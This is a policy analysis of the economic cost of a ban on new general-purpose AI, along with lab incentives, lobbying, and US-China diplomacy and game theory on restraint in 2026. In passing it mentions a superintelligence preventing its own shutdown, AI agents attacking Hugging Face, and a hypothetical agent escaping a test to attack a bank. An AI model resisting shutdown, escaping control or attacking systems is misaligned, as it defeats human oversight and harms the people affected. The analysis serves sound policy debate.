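MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave one of the lowest estimates of AI's benefits in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, total productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving.

Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of tasks that AI could affect, and assumed that companies could profitably use it for 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments with writers and customer-service workers suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 15%:

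0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

This is the gain in total factor productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and equipment, over the whole decade. The method is easy to check, but its inputs describe the AI of about 2023. If companies could profitably use AI for 80% of the affected tasks and saved twice as much on each as the estimate assumes, the same formula would give about 5%. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which are most of what AI companies promise.

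### Wachter and Wachter's estimate from investment

Managers who invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI presumably expect to earn it back. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) therefore use companies' spending to infer how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even.

The calculation covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and the software company Oracle, which together spent $155 billion on capital projects in 2022, before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If $155 billion was just enough to replace that loss, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. Their actual and expected capital spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion.

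Suppose AI becomes B times as productive. In the model, the companies then want B times as much equipment. In the first year they replace what wore out and expand to the new level, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × B) = 2,452

Solving this gives B ≈ 2.7, the rise in productivity in the AI sector. That sector produced only about 3% of American output before the boom, so the effect on the whole economy is much smaller. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this boom alone would raise GDP by 5.4% by 2030. They also model further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. One more would bring the total gain to 19.7%, and two more to 58.2%.

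The 50% is an assumption that represents maximum uncertainty, so it is little evidence of how likely those outcomes are. The 2.7 has better support, but it measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter call it an upper bound on the true gain because the companies could be in a bubble, as happened when companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter also count $1,090 billion of spending for 2027, which no company has formally promised. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, B would fall to about 2.4.

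### Furman's estimate of the effects so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy so far with one that had no data-centre boom.

By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, mostly computers, which add nothing to American GDP, so the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people feel richer and spend more, which brought the total to about 0.6%.

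These figures measure the effect of building data centres but exclude any gain from using AI. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree that the effect on productivity has been small so far, and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

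Furman is more hopeful about the future. The Chinese journalist 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, reports Furman's forecast that annual growth in output per hour will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. After ten years, output per hour would be about 10% higher than without the rise. Furman estimates that only about a tenth of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Acemoglu estimates what early models can save on existing tasks, Furman's simulation measures construction and share prices, and Wachter and Wachter infer what managers expect from models that mostly don't exist yet. A ban on new general-purpose models would mainly prevent the gains that Wachter and Wachter try to measure.

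### The net cost of a partial ban

A partial ban costs only the output that the banned systems would have added beyond what narrow AI and any permitted general models can produce. Russell's $13,500 trillion is therefore the wrong figure for the cost of such a ban.

Stopping would cost much less if existing models stayed in use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, and companies would still have years of work left in learning how to do so. According to 冯, Furman thinks that companies use only a small part of what current models can do, and that productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved.

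The table shows how much the cost of a ban varies with the estimate used. It assumes that a ban takes effect now and leaves existing models legal. Acemoglu based his estimate on early models, so a ban would remove almost none of the gain he estimated. For Furman's forecast, the table assumes that existing models and narrow AI would provide half the gain. For Wachter and Wachter, it assumes that the first boom would go ahead and the ban would prevent later ones.

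| Estimate | Gain in output from all AI | Gain that would remain | Net cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | About 0 |
| Furman's forecast, over ten years | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wachter and Wachter, one more boom by 2030 | 19.7% | 5.4% | 14.3% |
| Wachter and Wachter, two more booms by 2030 | 58.2% | 5.4% | 52.8% |

On Furman's forecast, the ban would eventually cost the United States about $1.6 trillion a year at the current size of its economy. The economy would grow by about 2% a year instead of 2.5%, a difference few voters would notice in any one year.

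The assumptions are crude. The cost would be lower if engineers who could no longer build general models made narrow ones much better, or if the law banned only superintelligence and let weaker general models keep improving. It would be higher if regulators were slow to grant exemptions, or if uncertainty scared investors away from legal AI. A ban would also probably stop some of the 2027 investment that Wachter and Wachter's first boom depends on.

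Stopping would also slow the economy in the short term. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, economic growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which would not be a recession. But in *What If*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model, used for the estimate, handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small effects. A wave of bankruptcies among indebted data-centre companies could do more damage than the model predicts. However, a partial ban should do less damage than the end of the whole boom, since companies would still need chips to run existing models.

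### When to give up growth to avoid extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much growth a society should give up to avoid extinction. In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it and then stops, keeping the wealth it has gained.

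The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones assumes that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six times what a person spends in a year, which is based on how much people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. Running AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate ÷ annual risk > value of a year of life, in years of spending

At the start, a year of life is worth 6 times annual spending. This is less than 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and each year of life becomes worth more. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times annual spending.

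How soon this happens depends on γ (gamma), which economists use to measure how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as their income grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

| γ | Years to run AI | Living standards at the end | Total chance of extinction |
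|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, it should stop after less than five years. Many economists use values of about 2 or higher, and Wachter and Wachter use 3 in their main results. Jones's formulas imply that even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-off 14% risk of extinction if γ is 2, or 8% if γ is 3.

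The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2% rather than 1%, the ratio would be 10% ÷ 2% = 5. That is below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

Jones compares risky AI with no AI, but a partial ban would keep some of the growth without most of the risk. The growth rate in the formula should therefore include only the extra growth from the banned systems. Dividing that rate by six gives the highest annual risk worth accepting today.

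| Extra growth from the banned AI | Highest annual risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 10 points a year (Jones's example) | 1.7% |
| 7.5 points (Wachter and Wachter's two further booms) | 1.3% |
| 0.5 points (half of Furman's forecast) | 0.08% |

A 10% chance of extinction over the next ten years is a risk of about 1% a year. On half of Furman's forecast, that risk is twelve times the acceptable level, and a ban is clearly worth the cost. In Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario, the risk is just about acceptable for a while. The case for a ban is therefore strongest if superintelligence is dangerous and new models add only moderately to growth. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 100,000 a year should oppose a ban on any of these growth estimates.

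The calculation assumes that a ban removes the whole risk. If a poorly enforced ban removed only half of it, the annual risk would have to be twice as high to justify the ban. The model also assumes that people can switch AI off whenever they choose. If a superintelligence could prevent that, development would have to stop before anyone built one.

Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens lives by curing diseases, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. A person who cared only about living as long as possible would accept nearly a 50% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. The prospect of longer lives is probably the best economic argument against a ban. It is weaker against a partial ban that leaves specialised medical and biological models legal, though better general models might find some cures sooner.

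### Who would lose money

A ban that was good for society could still ruin some very powerful companies. Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion, and much of that value depends on future models. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Anthropic is also due to pay them and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Chipmakers, electricity suppliers and companies that borrowed to build data centres would also lose sales.

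Ordinary savers would share the losses. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT came out. Anyone with a pension invested in a broad share index owns part of those seven companies. Politicians willing to bankrupt an AI lab might still worry about millions of voters' retirement savings.

The losses would be smaller if companies could keep selling their existing models. A ban on training would save the labs money, because they would no longer need to build an expensive new model every few months to keep up with one another. But prices would probably fall as competitors caught up with models that could no longer improve, so shareholders would be unlikely to welcome the ban.

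### Lobbying and elections

The industry has spent heavily to influence politicians, though the sums are tiny compared with its investments. Meta spent over $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The four companies that spend the most on capital projects now put about $100 million into them every hour, so the industry could afford to spend far more on politics if a ban looked likely.

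Some of the industry's political spending supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided over licensing and audits, but a serious attempt to ban new general-purpose models might unite it in opposition.

Despite the industry's money, members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats in November than those who opposed them, Mollman reports. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. But voters can see a data centre and its effect on their bills. Lobbyists usually have more influence over technical details that few people follow, such as how a law counts training compute or defines an exemption.

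### Why labs ask for rules and keep building

According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It then raised more than $100 billion on the stock market to develop that technology further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He describes its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

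A responsible AI executive might sincerely ask for a ban on general-purpose AI research and keep building until it passed. Suppose five equally advanced companies together create a 10% risk of extinction. If one quits, the other four will take over its customers, and the risk might fall only to 9.5%. The company would give up a trillion dollars for that small reduction. A law that stopped all five could remove most of the risk, and no company would lose customers to the others. But an executive who only wants to get rich, and knows the law won't pass, could make the same argument.

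One way to tell sincere concern about safety from marketing is to look at what a company does when safety conflicts with its interests. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). That suggests its views aren't purely marketing, although the warning is one of many in over 90 pages on risks of every kind. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing. The draft bill that Anthropic has circulated is also weaker than the one Trahan proposed.

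Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to keep developing general-purpose AI. The company is legally required to weigh its mission of safe development alongside their returns, and The Straits Times reports that its founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a special share. The founders could vote to stop, but the company has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. The total equals eleven years of revenue at its current run rate. To pay those bills, Anthropic will need sales to keep growing quickly, which probably means releasing better models. Each new spending contract makes a later ban more expensive for the company and gives its suppliers and lenders more reason to oppose one.

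## The United States, China and the UN Security Council in 2026

An American law could stop OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, but it couldn't stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. The United States and China are therefore in the same position as two AI companies with no law to stop them. Each might gain by continuing while the other stops, and neither can order the other to stop.

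### When restraint becomes the better choice

Suppose each country can either race to build superintelligence or hold back. The table shows both countries' scores for each outcome, with the American score first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and China faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

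That table ignores the chance that a superintelligence destroys both countries, whoever builds it. Suppose this danger costs each country 2 points on average whenever anyone races:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| US races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If China holds back, the United States now prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is 3 rather than the 2 it would get from racing. If China races, the United States still prefers to race, because holding back alone would leave it behind and still exposed to the danger. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

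Call the expected loss from the danger L, and the chance that the other country really holds back q. Holding back gains L − 1 points if the other country does the same and loses 1 point if it doesn't. It is therefore the better choice when:

q × (L − 1) > 1 − q, or more simply q × L > 1

With L at 2, a government must be more than 50% confident that its rival will comply. With L at 1.25 the threshold is 80%, and with L below 1 no level of confidence is enough. Inspections can help a government reach the threshold. If it starts out 50% confident and inspectors would catch a cheat 75% of the time, a clean report raises its confidence to 80%. A government that fears superintelligence more can therefore accept weaker inspections. But both governments must put L above 1. If Chinese leaders put it at 0.5, they will race however much American leaders fear superintelligence.

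### A race in which information is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety competing AI teams give up. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI is safe. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, its maximum, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

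The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams at maximum enmity, with skill between 0 and 2. Precautions can't go above 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's skill | Maximum skill ÷ 2e | 0% |
| Their own skill only | Winner's skill ÷ (1 + e) | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | Winner's lead ÷ e | 42% |

More information makes the race more dangerous here. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little by cutting corners, but one that knows it is behind may have to cut corners to win, and a leader that sees a close rival has to do the same. The last two rows can swap places if skill matters less and enmity is lower, though knowing nothing is still safest. More competitors also increase the danger; with five teams, the 0% in the first row becomes 60%.

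This is weaker evidence against inspections than it seems, because the teams in the model can't agree to stop and they learn how capable their rivals are, whereas a treaty needs evidence that a rival is complying. Inspectors should therefore try to confirm that nobody is carrying out a prohibited training run while revealing as little as possible about how good each side's AI models are. Publishing test scores without any agreement could well do harm.

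### The Security Council, 23 September

AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly. Aguirre notes that on Monday a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Wednesday, France convened a Security Council meeting to hear from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

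Sam Altman of OpenAI told the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He wanted international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A company could comply with all of these proposals and still build superintelligence. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

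Britain and France were receptive to the executives' warnings. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to create new global governance.

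The American refusal matters because the Security Council is one of the few bodies that could impose a ban on every country at once. In 2004 it required all states to outlaw helping terrorists and other private groups to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in principle require them to outlaw superintelligence too, which would bind countries that refused to join a treaty. But the United States and China could each veto this. The UN seems to be neither leading on AI nor shut out of it yet, as Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz (2026) in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

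### The September summit

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Security Council meeting. The Sunday before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

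At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries could ensure that AI was "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which meant that he still opposed guardrails, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

The United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Neither agreement limits what anyone may build, and both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s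 Xi*, 2026).

An incident channel is still worth having. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call could stop Chinese officials from thinking the attack was deliberate. But the channel does little to raise q, each country's confidence that the other is holding back, because it covers accidents, not secret projects.

Chinese commentators seemed to want more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, suggested that the November dialogue should define a serious loss of control, set deadlines for reporting one and decide what happens to a country that doesn't report. It also quoted someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying they had left specific issues for November because time was short.

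### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China.

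Xi and Trump met for an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention any limit on development. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

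The one specific result was about military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it restricts how armies use AI, not how capable companies may make it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes what sounds like a broader deal on safety. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks support that, unless "minimum guardrails" refers to the military agreement.

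It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue planned for November. Xinhua and Bessent describe only the leaders' talks, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. In the commentary, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared release standards would be a useful step because they would give each country some practice in judging the other's tests, but they would not cover models that companies never release.

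Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, so trade may well take up most of their time.

### China's position and conduct

China's stated position is friendlier to international rules than America's. Xi has spoken about human control of AI, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive groups around it (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She was responding to an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. At the Security Council, Chinese ambassador Fu Cong accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

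None of this commits China to stopping. "Human control" could mean a ban on superintelligence or an obedient superintelligence that belongs to the Chinese government. China is also behind, so it has an interest in rules that slow the leading country and in norms that make technology free to copy. That doesn't show that Xi is insincere. An offer of inspections that applied equally to both countries would test his sincerity, but neither government has publicly made one.

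Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of powerful models, although Alibaba withheld those of its latest flagship. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it led all open-weight models on one independent index a month later. Open weights help poorer countries and small companies, but each release raises the capability of the AI that would remain in circulation after a ban.

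The two countries also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

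If the American official is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. A Chinese company can copy skills from Claude or GPT for far less than it cost to develop them, but only after someone has built a model with those skills.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 but has more memory. He also said that China had ordered few of them because it wanted to build its own, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". The November rules extend the controls to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

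Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. On that assumption, halving a rival's computing power would set it back by roughly ln 2 / ln 3 years, or seven and a half months. The delay could be shorter if the rival can distil other people's models, or longer if it also needs chips for experiments.

The controls do not slow American companies, which can train models of any size. In the payoff tables, they reduce China's gain from racing but leave the American gain the same or larger. In the race model, a leader whose skill everyone can see takes more precautions as its lead grows, so supporters could argue that the controls help if the leader uses the time for safety. But the model also divides the lead by enmity, so controls that double both leave the leader no more careful. Bessent gave a competitive reason for keeping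 the lead, calling it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

US export controls on chips have given American officials experience in tracing them, which inspectors would need under a future treaty. But the controls also push China to build its own chip industry, and a treaty that tracks chips from a few foreign factories would be much harder to enforce once China could make large numbers at home. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but so far it has kept the two issues separate.

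### Could one country stop alone?

How long the United States could pause without falling behind China depends on its lead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at around six months in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. METR estimates that American companies' best internal models are about two months ahead of the ones they sell, so the full gap may be closer to nine months.

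The United States' seven-month lead over China is large at the current pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind can manage tasks only about a quarter as long. Still, seven months is very little time to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence. If the United States alone permanently stopped general-purpose AI research, it would probably just give China the lead.

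China might take longer to overtake than the gap suggests. Its companies would have no new American models to distil and fewer new American papers to read, and they would still be short of chips. They would also progress more slowly once in the lead, because nobody would have shown which methods work. However, American researchers who lost their jobs might take their knowledge to China. A reasonable but untested guess seems to be that an American halt could last roughly one to two years before a Chinese company went clearly beyond today's frontier.

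China would lose a good deal by halting alone, and the world would be only slightly safer, since American companies are closer to superintelligence and would carry on. A single company is in an even weaker position. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

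A temporary pause is the more promising form of unilateral restraint. The United States could pause for six months, let foreign inspectors confirm it, and say that it would resume unless China accepted the same limits. If Chinese leaders fear superintelligence enough, holding back would be their best response. If they don't, the United States could resume having lost most of its lead but not yet fallen behind. Only the leading country can make this offer with so little risk of falling behind, and that risk grows as the gap narrows.

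On the draft treaty's timetable, six months would be enough to gather the known chips but not to develop tamper-resistant chip controls. The United States and China would therefore need to build and test their inspection methods before any pause began, and they could start without either agreeing to pause.
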